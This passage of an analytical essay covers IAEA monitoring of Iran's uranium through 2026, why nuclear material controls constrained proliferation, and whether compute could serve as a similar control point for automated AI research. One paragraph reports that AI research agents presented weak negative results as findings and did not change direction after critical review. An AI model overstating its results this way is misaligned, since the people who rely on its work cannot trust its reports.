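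Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants, but they already knew less about the rest of the program. Some cameras kept recording for a time, but Iran held the recordings. In late 2021, according to International Crisis Group, Grossi told the board that his confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had "significantly further declined". So the agency had lost track of Iran's centrifuges years before it lost track of the uranium.

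### The stockpile on 13 June 2025

The last detailed figures for Iran's uranium are for the day Israel began bombing. They come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its board. Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, of which 9,040.5 kilograms were in the form that centrifuges use. The table breaks down the 9,040.5 kilograms by enrichment range. Its last two columns are calculated from the top of each range, so they are upper limits.

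| Enrichment | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 (kg) | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 | 48 | 0.6 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 | 301 | 4.0 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 | 37 | 0.5 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 | 265 | 10.6 |

(The 20 percent row treats the uranium as just below the line for highly enriched material. Above the line, it would count as 1.5 significant quantities.)

The 60 percent material made up 5 percent of this uranium by weight but about two thirds of its significant quantities. It had been through nearly all the separative work needed for weapon-grade uranium. No other non-weapon state in the NPT has enriched uranium to this level. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025), Grossi said the 60 percent material could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, but that this did not mean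 Iran had a weapon.

Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms. The plants were still running, so the agency estimated the other 8 kilograms, the latest production, from Iran's declarations and past operating records. The uncertainty was less than a fifth of a significant quantity, so the IAEA knew the size of the stock very well on that day.

### The strikes and the loss of continuity of knowledge

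On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The finding concerned undeclared material and activities at several undeclared places, not the uranium enriched to 60 percent, which Iran had declared. On the same day Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel's attack began that morning.

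The United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, joining Israel, which bombed Iranian nuclear sites until 24 June. The attacks affected seven declared facilities that had held nuclear material, including three enrichment plants. They also damaged workshops in Tehran and Karaj that made centrifuge parts, according to an IAEA update. The agency stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law that suspended cooperation with the agency.

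In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites that autumn, including the Tehran Research Reactor, so later reports that they had seen only the Bushehr power station since the 2025 war are wrong. But Iran did not let them into any of the bombed facilities, and in November the agency told member states that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material there.

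The Cairo agreement did not last long. Britain, France and Germany had started a process to restore the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted, and the sanctions returned on 28 September, about three weeks before the option to restore them would have expired. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025) reports that Iran said it would suspend the agreement. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, after the board passed another resolution.

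In February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The IAEA asked to check the material. Iran refused, saying that the tunnels had come under illegal attack and that normal safeguards were impossible while the threats continued. The agency also offered to review the design of the new Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran, which would not have required inspectors to enter a bombed site, but it did not receive the information. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

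### Whether the 2026 war hit nuclear sites

Accounts of the 2026 war disagree about whether it damaged nuclear sites, partly because the IAEA's first statement was soon out of date. On 2 March Grossi told the board that there were no indications of damage to nuclear facilities, and the Dutch nuclear regulator ANVS (2026) repeated this to the public. A day later the IAEA confirmed from satellite images that entrance buildings at the underground enrichment plant at Natanz were damaged. It saw no further damage to the plant, according to Daily Maverick (2026).

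More strikes followed, one of which destroyed a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr. At the end of March the IAEA saw severe damage to the heavy water plant at Khondab. The American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* counts Khondab as a nuclear facility, but the IAEA does not, because the plant holds no declared nuclear material.

According to the IAEA's June report, the attacks in the second war hit the sites of some nuclear facilities, but the confirmed damage to facilities under safeguards was slight compared with 2025. The war had a greater effect on access than on the facilities. It halted inspections again, and by mid-November they had resumed only at Bushehr. Inspections there help little with the main problem, because the operating reactor uses Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent.

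On 17 June Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its stockpile of enriched uranium on site, with the IAEA watching, as part of a final agreement. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. These details come from a Persian version of the IAEA's November report, posted on the Iranian news site Tabnak.

### The referral to the Security Council

On 9 September 2026 the board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. The resolution passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against it (Al-Monitor, 2026). The resolution again concerned the older dispute over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect the traces are evidence of a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003 (Jamaica Gleaner, *Nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026),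 while Iran says its programme has always been peaceful.

The four governments that proposed the resolution argued that the board had no choice. The agency's statute requires the board to report non-compliance, and the board had put this off at five meetings since June 2025, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). However, it is not always clear what counts as non-compliance. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* points out that neither the NPT nor the safeguards agreements use the term, and that the board has never agreed on a definition. The lack of a definition lets the board treat unusual cases differently, but it also makes it easier for a state to call a finding political.

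Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, immediately called the resolution a "political tool" and suggested that inspections were impossible during a war, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Iran's mission in Vienna added, in a note published by the Iranian news agency Mehr, that the safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. Grossi answers that a state cannot suspend its legal obligations on its own.

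Safety and security concerns explain only part of why Iran has restricted inspections. The safety concern is valid, since the IAEA itself withdrew its inspectors for that reason. Iran also fears that information given to the agency could help an enemy choose targets. But inspectors have worked safely at Bushehr during the same conflict, and Iran also kept them away from the Tehran Research Reactor, which the 2025 attacks had not damaged.

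The referral gives the Security Council little new leverage. The earlier sanctions had already returned, and Russia and China, which voted against the referral, can veto further measures.

### A plant without a known address

On 13 November 2026 the IAEA told member states that it did not know the exact location of the enrichment plant at Isfahan, its status, or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel complex, but one senior diplomat said its whereabouts remained unknown, according to the Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). The agency believes that much of the uranium enriched to 60 percent was in those tunnels. That month Iran told the agency that talks on inspections could not proceed while the American president threatened new attacks, but promised to resume full safeguards once conditions allowed,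 according to The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

The uranium is as easy to count as it was before the war, but no inspectors are there to count it. They would normally check such material every month, and by then they had not done so for 17 months. The figure of 440.9 kilograms is an accurate count of the uranium on one day in June 2025. Since then Iran may have moved the uranium, lost some of it under rubble or enriched it further, and the figure would not reflect any of these changes.

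The gaps also make one another worse. A small plant would be enough to finish enriching the uranium, and the agency cannot rule one out, because it cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has or where the Isfahan plant is.

The IAEA has concluded that it cannot verify that Iran has not diverted the uranium. That would be equally true if all the cylinders were untouched in a collapsed tunnel, and none of this is evidence of diversion. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that remote monitoring had shown no attempt to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities. He added that "nothing replaces access", according to Arab News (2026). Other governments therefore have to act on suspicion, and those who fear the worst can cite the same missing information as those who urge patience.

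Even if inspectors return, they may not be able to account for all the nuclear material. They can measure what Iran shows them and compare it with the figures for June 2025. If the total is too low, they will have to decide whether the bombing scattered the rest or somebody took it. The old records will become less useful the longer the inspectors' return is delayed.

A similar question about Syria stayed open for well over a decade. Israel bombed a building there in 2007. The IAEA had not known about the building, but later concluded that it was very likely an undeclared reactor. Syria's government denied this and stopped cooperating. In September 2026 Grossi announced that the agency had resolved its outstanding questions about Syria, and he credited the country's openness, according to Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026). By then the government that had kept the secret had fallen, and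 its successors had little reason to keep it.

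## How much of the record the material controls explain

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that an American president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had them at the time. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have since joined them, bringing the total to nine. South Africa also built a few weapons but dismantled them around 1990. SIPRI counted 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 percent of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

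The gap between 25 and nine is a poor measure of what the controls achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban and describing what might happen if such efforts failed. Officials at the time also tended to count countries that could build a bomb, many of which may never have wanted one.

### The states that tried

Governments that made a serious attempt are a more useful starting point. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) lists 17 states that pursued nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009. The data come from the political scientist Christopher Way, who counts a state only if it took an important step, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology with no other use. Seven of the 17 succeeded. If all 17 had built weapons and kept them, there would now be 20 nuclear-armed states, counting the United States, Russia and Britain, which started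 earlier, and that number is in the middle of Kennedy's range.

The table sorts the ten that did not succeed by what mainly ended the attempt. Most had several causes, so the grouping is rough.

| Main reason the attempt ended | States |
|---|---|
| Change of government or policy at home | Argentina, Australia, Brazil |
| American pressure, including on reprocessing | South Korea, Taiwan |
| War or air attack | Iraq, Syria |
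| Seizure of a shipment, then a settlement | Libya |
| Shortage of money and foreign help | Egypt |
| Unresolved | Iran |

Controls on material and equipment played a visible part in South Korea, Taiwan and Libya, and probably some part in Egypt, but nowhere did they work alone. They also cannot directly explain the states that never tried. Miller lists 28 states that had a nuclear power programme by 2009 and had not pursued weapons, including Japan, West Germany, Canada and Sweden. (The list counts some dissolved states and their successors separately.)

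### Allies under pressure

South Korea and Taiwan are the best evidence that alliances mattered. Both depended on the United States for their defence, and both became interested in a bomb when they felt less safe. South Korea started its programme after the United States withdrew a division of troops in 1971. To stop it buying the French reprocessing plant, American officials warned that the whole relationship, including military protection, was at risk.

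Taiwan began work on nuclear weapons after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada, similar to the one India used for its 1974 explosion, and looked for a way to reprocess the fuel. Under American pressure it promised in 1976 not to reprocess fuel, but secretly resumed the project in the 1980s. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at its nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. The American government then made Taiwan shut down the reactor.

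An alliance can reduce a state's need for a bomb, and the threat of losing the alliance gives it another reason not to build one. But Britain and France built weapons as American allies, while Sweden and Switzerland considered building them and dropped the idea without an American security guarantee.

The two cases also show that pressure and material controls are hard to separate. American officials could object to a reprocessing plant because plutonium is useless for weapons until someone extracts it from spent fuel, and because few countries sold such plants. In the 1970s the United States opposed exports of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. According to Miller, it prevented at least some of the exports or got stricter safeguards in every case.

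### Why sanctions look less effective than they are

Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) finds that since the late 1970s sanctions have deterred governments from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have not halted programmes already running. Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made the American threat of sanctions credible, so states that depended heavily on the United States had good reason not to start. Only isolated regimes with less to lose went ahead, and they were the least likely to give in once sanctioned. Sanctions have therefore mostly failed if judged only by the programmes they stopped.

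Suppose ten governments are tempted to build a bomb. Eight depend on the United States and drop the idea because they fear sanctions, while two isolated ones continue and ignore the sanctions that follow. Anyone who counts only the cases in which the United States imposed sanctions will find two failures in two attempts, even though the threat of sanctions stopped the other eight governments.

Miller supports this with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a dataset of American sanctions, and the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. The argument explains why attempts became rarer and why the remaining ones were so persistent. But Miller's measure of vulnerability includes military as well as economic dependence on the United States. States that depend on it militarily often have its protection too, so some of the restraint that looks like fear of sanctions may come from a weaker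 need for the bomb.

### The treaty as an exchange or a cartel

Diplomats often describe the NPT as an exchange, in which non-weapon states accept restraint in return for civil nuclear technology and progress on disarmament.

The civil side of this exchange was valuable to countries that wanted nuclear power, and the United States made some effort to keep it fair. When non-weapon states worried that inspections would expose their industries to espionage, President Johnson offered to put American civil plants under IAEA inspection as well.

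The nuclear powers have a much weaker record on disarmament. *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (Arms Control Association, 2026), an NGO statement to the 2026 review conference, argued that none of the five could credibly claim to be meeting this commitment. It pointed out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired without a replacement, that China was expanding its arsenal and that France had announced an increase. If restraint depended mainly on disarmament, more states should have left the treaty by now, but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

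A less flattering explanation is that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to set up the treaty and coerced other states into joining, as Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime (2015). Both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and they submitted identical drafts of the treaty in August 1967, during the Cold War. The Soviet Union also used fuel supplies and safeguards to control its client states' nuclear programmes. Other scholars give the weaker states more credit and show that some won concessions before they signed.

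The cartel was never complete, since India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and built weapons. But if the cartel explains much of the treaty's success, quarrels among the major powers endanger the treaty more than slow disarmament does.

The role of norms is the hardest to test. In the 1950s and 1960s a government could discuss a bomb fairly openly, as Sweden did, while most later programmes were secret and their governments denied them. This suggests that nuclear weapons had become less respectable, but fear of sanctions or an attack would have made governments just as secretive. Kemp wants to rely more on norms because he thinks technical controls are becoming less effective, but norms do little to restrain a government that does not care about its reputation.

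### Why power reactors rarely led to bombs

The controls were partly a response to the fear that nuclear power would spread nuclear weapons. A power programme could do this in three ways. It trains scientists and produces plutonium in its fuel, which gives a state some of the means to build a weapon. It creates an organisation that might want a weapons project to increase its own budget and prestige. It also gives the state a peaceful excuse for buying enrichment or reprocessing technology. Some research supports the concern. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that states with more civil nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to pursue weapons.

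Miller examined power programmes specifically and found that states with a power reactor in operation or under construction were not significantly more likely to start a weapons programme, or to succeed if they started one.

| Situation of the 17 states that pursued weapons | Number |
|---|---|
| No power programme during the pursuit | 7 |
| Power programme began after the weapons effort | 5 |
| Power programme began first | 5 |
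| Power reactor already operating before the pursuit (also included in the row above) | 1 |

Argentina was the one state with an operating reactor, and scholars disagree about whether it ever intended to build a bomb. Iran is also a doubtful example of a power programme coming first, because it stopped work on its reactor at Bushehr during the war with Iraq, and its weapons programme began during the same war.

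Miller's result may be compatible with Fuhrmann's, because a cooperation agreement can cover training or a research reactor, which may help a weapons programme more than a power station would. Also, because so few states have pursued weapons, a moderate effect of power programmes might not be statistically significant.

Miller gives two political reasons why the technical advantage did not matter more. A power programme attracts attention, because it involves buying equipment abroad, building large visible sites and, usually, accepting inspections. It also gives a state more to lose, because it could be cut off from reactor fuel if caught building a bomb. When he wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

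Secret programmes without power reactors were harder to spot. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought that a bomb by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign reactor, but Iraq was turning to enrichment. American intelligence also did not discover Israel's programme until a few years after it began.

Miller calls the old fear of nuclear power partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because it led governments to adopt the safeguards and export conditions that made it less likely to come true. His findings suggest that these controls helped to close the civil route to a bomb, although a state that wanted one could still choose a secret route. The findings are therefore not an argument for relaxing the controls.

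### Why states accepted inspections

A treaty also needs a technology that governments are willing to let others inspect. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) explains why this was possible for nuclear technology and not for many others. Almost every military technology has civilian uses, and the paper examines how those uses affect arms control agreements. An agreement has to reveal enough to catch cheating without exposing a state's other secrets.

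How much inspectors need to see depends on how easily they can tell military from civil use. Vaynman and Volpe consider whether the military and civil versions of a technology look different, whether states develop and deploy them differently, and how quickly a state could convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but an armed drone can look much like a commercial one.

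How much an inspection might reveal depends on what the authors call integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. They judge it by the range of uses and by how cheaply a state can add another unit. If a technology is widely used, an inspector who comes to check one weapon may learn about many others, or about valuable commercial products. There is less to learn from inspecting a technology with only a few specialised uses.

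Together these two questions produce four situations.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Few obstacles to agreement. Example: long-range rockets since 1970. 2 episodes | States need close inspections and can usually tolerate them. Examples: nuclear and chemical technology. 6 episodes |
| **Many uses** | States limit inspections or rely on their own intelligence. Examples: aircraft and warships. 16 episodes | States need close inspections but cannot accept them. Examples: cyber weapons and recent drones. 5 episodes |

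To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every type of weapon and weapon platform that states have used since the industrial revolution. They drew on existing lists of technologies and checked them against arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. They left out logistics, general manufacturing methods, and components such as semiconductors. Governments have had little reason to limit these as weapons, and including them would have made the theory look stronger than it was.

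This gave them 24 technologies. They counted some twice because the technology had changed so much over time, which made 29 episodes. For each episode they rated both dimensions as high or low, rating military and civil integration separately. They then looked at whether states reached an agreement, what monitoring it included, and what negotiators had said about the obstacles. They judged that 23 episodes strongly supported the theory, one supported it moderately and five were neutral.

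The score is weaker evidence because the ratings require judgement and the people who proposed the theory made them. The technologies that changed over time are better evidence. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree to freeze their missiles, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s Soviet space rockets and missiles looked different and used different sites, and the two countries agreed on missile limits without on-site inspections.

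Satellites, by contrast, acquired many more uses in the 1970s, and it became harder to tell a spacecraft that could repair a satellite from one that could destroy it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed. Technology is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because relations between the superpowers also changed over these years, but the negotiators themselves complained about verification.

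Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses. An inspector has to go inside an enrichment plant to check what it is making, but learns little there about a country's tanks, aircraft or wider economy. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no concern about military secrets outside the nuclear programme. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, because this would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack.

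This explains how intrusive inspections could be acceptable, but not why governments wanted an agreement. Three of the six episodes in the same group as nuclear technology produced no agreement. Vaynman and Volpe do not claim to explain why governments wanted one, since they set out to isolate the effect of technology from politics.

### How much of the boundary is physical

Vaynman and Volpe write in the appendix to their study that there is "no technical basis to draw a boundary" between civil and military nuclear technology. This is true of the plants but overstated for fissile material. The controls rest on a real physical difference between civil and military material, though their exact limits are largely political.

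| | Physical difference | What governments chose |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Ordinary reactor fuel needs further enrichment before use in a weapon | The 20 percent line, and 3.67 percent in Iran's 2015 deal |
| Plutonium | It stays mixed with radioactive waste until someone reprocesses the fuel | Whether a country may own a reprocessing plant |
| Quantity | A weapon needs some minimum amount | The IAEA's significant quantities |
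| Plants | The same plant can serve both purposes | The NPT permits them under inspection |

William Foster, who led the American side in the NPT negotiations, told the Senate in 1968 that a comprehensive definition of prohibited activities was not possible. The treaty therefore banned the weapon but left enrichment and reprocessing legal under safeguards. When supplier states met in the 1970s, American diplomats wanted formal limits on exports of enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water technology. Other suppliers refused, and the group settled for a promise of restraint.

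A politically agreed limit on uranium enrichment can still be useful, even if nothing special happens to the uranium at that percentage. If a state exceeds the limit, other governments know that something has changed. But they can disagree over where the limit should be.

### The 2026 review conference

Political support for the system looked weak at the review conference in New York, which ended on 22 May 2026. Diplomats from 130 states had negotiated for four weeks, but the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the final draft forward because he saw no consensus. According to Arms Control Today, he said that more than one section had caused difficulties, but that an important reason was a paragraph saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the magazine that the United States had insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and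 objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

Negotiators seeking a compromise had already removed much of the substance from the text. Geo News reports that they dropped a reference to Iran's non-compliance, a statement of concern about North Korea's programme, and a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

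The last NPT review conference to agree on a final document was in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). In 2015 the dispute was over a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a pattern of deadlock over a single regional issue and argues that the conferences should not focus on such issues. But the divisions went beyond the Middle East. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found them in all three parts of the treaty's bargain, which are disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses.

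The dispute over Iran matters more than the conference's failure to agree on a document. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that in closing speeches the United States called Iran a "prolific treaty violator", while Iran accused the United States and its allies of trying to legitimise unlawful attacks on the country and its nuclear facilities. If other non-weapon states come to believe that inspections offer no protection, or that violations have no lasting consequences, they will have less reason to keep their side of the exchange.

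### Sufficient, necessary or a source of delay

The material controls were not sufficient. Pakistan built a bomb despite export restrictions, and North Korea built one after joining the NPT and accepting inspections. Most states that could have built weapons but did not were also held back by something else, such as an alliance, the risk of sanctions or a lack of interest.

The controls also weren't necessary to restrain every state. Canada, for example, would probably have stayed without nuclear weapons under much looser rules. But the controls were probably necessary for the treaty as a whole, because a government that gives up the bomb wants to know that its rivals have done the same. An American official argued in 1967 that the NPT would be ineffective in many countries without safeguards, since outsiders could often locate a nuclear plant but could not tell what went on inside it. Inspectors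 would have had much less to check without a material to measure.

The controls mainly delay a government that has decided to build a bomb and warn other governments. That was enough in South Korea and Taiwan, because both depended on the United States, which found out in time. In Iran, inspectors gave other governments years of precise warning, but those governments could not agree on how to respond.

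## Whether AI research automation depends on a scarce input

Nuclear controls slowed the spread of weapons because every weapons programme needed fissile material. AI research uses several inputs, and which of them could serve as a control point depends partly on how much of the research AI systems already do.

### How far the automation has gone

Two leading AI companies published figures on this in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It relies on agents, AI models that write code, run experiments and use other software over many steps. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had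 run for less time than the staff worked. Running time can overstate how much agents contribute, because an agent can run all day and produce nothing useful. When agents succeeded at tasks of four to eight hours, people had to step in at least once more than half the time, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated its research work on a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude had reached level 4 on 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. At that level it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work had reached level 5. Anthropic built the measure from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's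 *AI's role in building AI surging?*, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

An independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), found weaker results. It took the research questions of two papers that were not yet public and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers clearly failed, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats but did not change direction. A repeat of one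 experiment with an OpenAI model had similar results. However, two papers are a very small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and stronger models have appeared since.

The company figures and the test results are fairly consistent. Agents now do much of the coding and run many of the experiments, while people choose the questions and judge the answers. Agents are also much better at reproducing research than at doing something new. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems' success rate on CORE-Bench, a test of rerunning published studies from their code and data, rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

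Both agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Extra computing power would probably not have made them succeed, because they lacked judgement.

### Ideas and researchers

Research depends on ideas, such as a more efficient way to train a model, and good ones are becoming harder to find. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that researchers can find each idea only once and have already used some of the easiest, such as removing duplicated text from training data. But once an idea is known, any number of people can use it at once. The consultants of 1946 rejected secrecy as a lasting defence for much the same reason.

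Nuclear history suggests that secrets don't last long. In one of the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project. He concludes that even a company as well guarded as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas at a similar rate, and that rivals would stay close behind. AI companies can still gain some time by keeping their methods secret. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that they have published little about how the results of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, improve with scale.

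Skilled researchers are scarce too, and nobody can copy them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training models. Hiring more people may not make up for a lack of talent. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

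However, researchers are an input that AI companies are trying to replace. According to The Decoder, human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, so the company has a strong reason to automate that too. A government that controlled where AI researchers could work would therefore lose influence as automation advanced. Controls on fissile material don't weaken in this way, because building one bomb doesn't reduce the amount of material needed for the next.

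### Model weights

Automated research also needs a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The weights of the best models are scarce at first, because training is expensive and the leading companies mostly keep their weights private.

But a copy of the file costs almost nothing and works as well as the original. Inspectors have some chance of noticing a plutonium theft because the owner has less left, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so no inventory would show a loss. Publishing the weights is even harder to reverse, because the company cannot recall the copies. Hatz's review reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on AI hardware, see no direct nuclear parallel to this risk and accept that it could undermine such controls.

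Open-weight models, whose weights are published, are not far behind the best private ones. Stanford University's AI institute put the top private model's lead at 3.3 percent in March 2026, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024 (Stanford HAI, 2026). The figures appear to come from Arena, a leaderboard on which people choose between two models' answers. On that scale, 3.3 percent is about 50 points, which should let the leading model win about 57 percent of its contests. The gap may be wider in research, because a vote on a single answer does not test whether a model can run experiments for several days.

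The weights of models that can automate a good deal of research will probably be released publicly some time after the first company has such models, unless companies or governments stop the release. But running many agents also takes a large number of chips. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and someone with the same weights but few chips could run far fewer.

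### Compute and the dispute over the nuclear analogy

Compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, is the input most like fissile material. A chip is a physical object that only one owner can hold, and a chip fully occupied with one job cannot do another. AI companies need chips to train models, test new ideas and run agents. Unlike the material in a bomb, however, a chip can be reused.

OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for progress and thinks it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic expects that if models could ever improve themselves without human help, the speed of improvement would depend almost entirely on available compute. Anthropic has also considered a future in which shortages of chips and energy slow progress, but thinks it unlikely because it has seen no sign of a slowdown so far.

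Several works in Hatz's review propose controls on chips modelled on those on fissile material. Hatz defends the comparison even where the two technologies differ, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

Horowitz and Kahn, who study defence technology, think the comparison does more harm than good. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they argue that nuclear export controls work like a cartel, which needs an "excludable" input, meaning one that its owners can keep from everyone else. They argue that AI has no such input. They accept that chips come closest, but point to large-scale smuggling, the prospect that other countries will learn to make advanced chips, and better algorithms that get more out of each chip.

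They also stress that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, and that an AI system's usefulness grows in proportion to its performance, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position. They would rather see AI rules develop through standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications.

Defenders of chip controls reply that hardware has advantages no other input shares. In Hatz's account, Sastry and colleagues argue that chips, unlike data and algorithms, are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. Another author in the review, Mauricio Baker, thinks checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear agreements if inspectors focused on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance. But Sastry and colleagues concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

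The obstacle for nuclear weapons programmes was usually the industrial capacity to turn uranium into weapon material, rather than the supply of uranium. Horowitz and Kahn therefore overstate the role of raw materials when they say that nuclear technology depends on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". Chips are also scarce because the industrial capacity to make them is scarce, so the comparison with nuclear technology holds better than Horowitz and Kahn allow. The history of the centrifuge supports their warning that this kind of scarcity can fade.

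Their point about AI's many uses is also weaker for research automation. Rules for AI in general would have to cover countless small users, but only a few organisations can run tens of thousands of research agents. That advantage would disappear if the same research needed far fewer chips.

### Whether research can proceed with less compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute. They collected data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek for the years from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using a lot more compute per employee, that would suggest that either input can stand in for the other. They estimated this relationship:

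ln(K / H) = σ ln(w / r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly the mix of compute and staff responds to their relative price. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing compute. If it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually holds research back no matter how much labour a company adds.

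This first version gave a σ of 2.58, which suggests that labour can replace compute fairly easily. But the best models keep growing, and researchers may need to test their ideas on models nearly as large. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. The estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that more labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

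The table applies their production formula to a case in which AI multiplies research labour while compute, or the number of experiments, stays the same. It assumes labour and compute start with equal weight.

| Value of σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | None |
| 0.89 | 2.9 times | 7.3 times | About 325 times |
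| 0 | No change | No change | No change |

The middle value comes from a check in the first version, in which Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They call the result qualitatively similar, but it falls on the other side of 1, though only by about one standard error. The side may not matter much because, as the table shows, a value just below 1 puts a ceiling on research so high that a company might take a long time to reach it.

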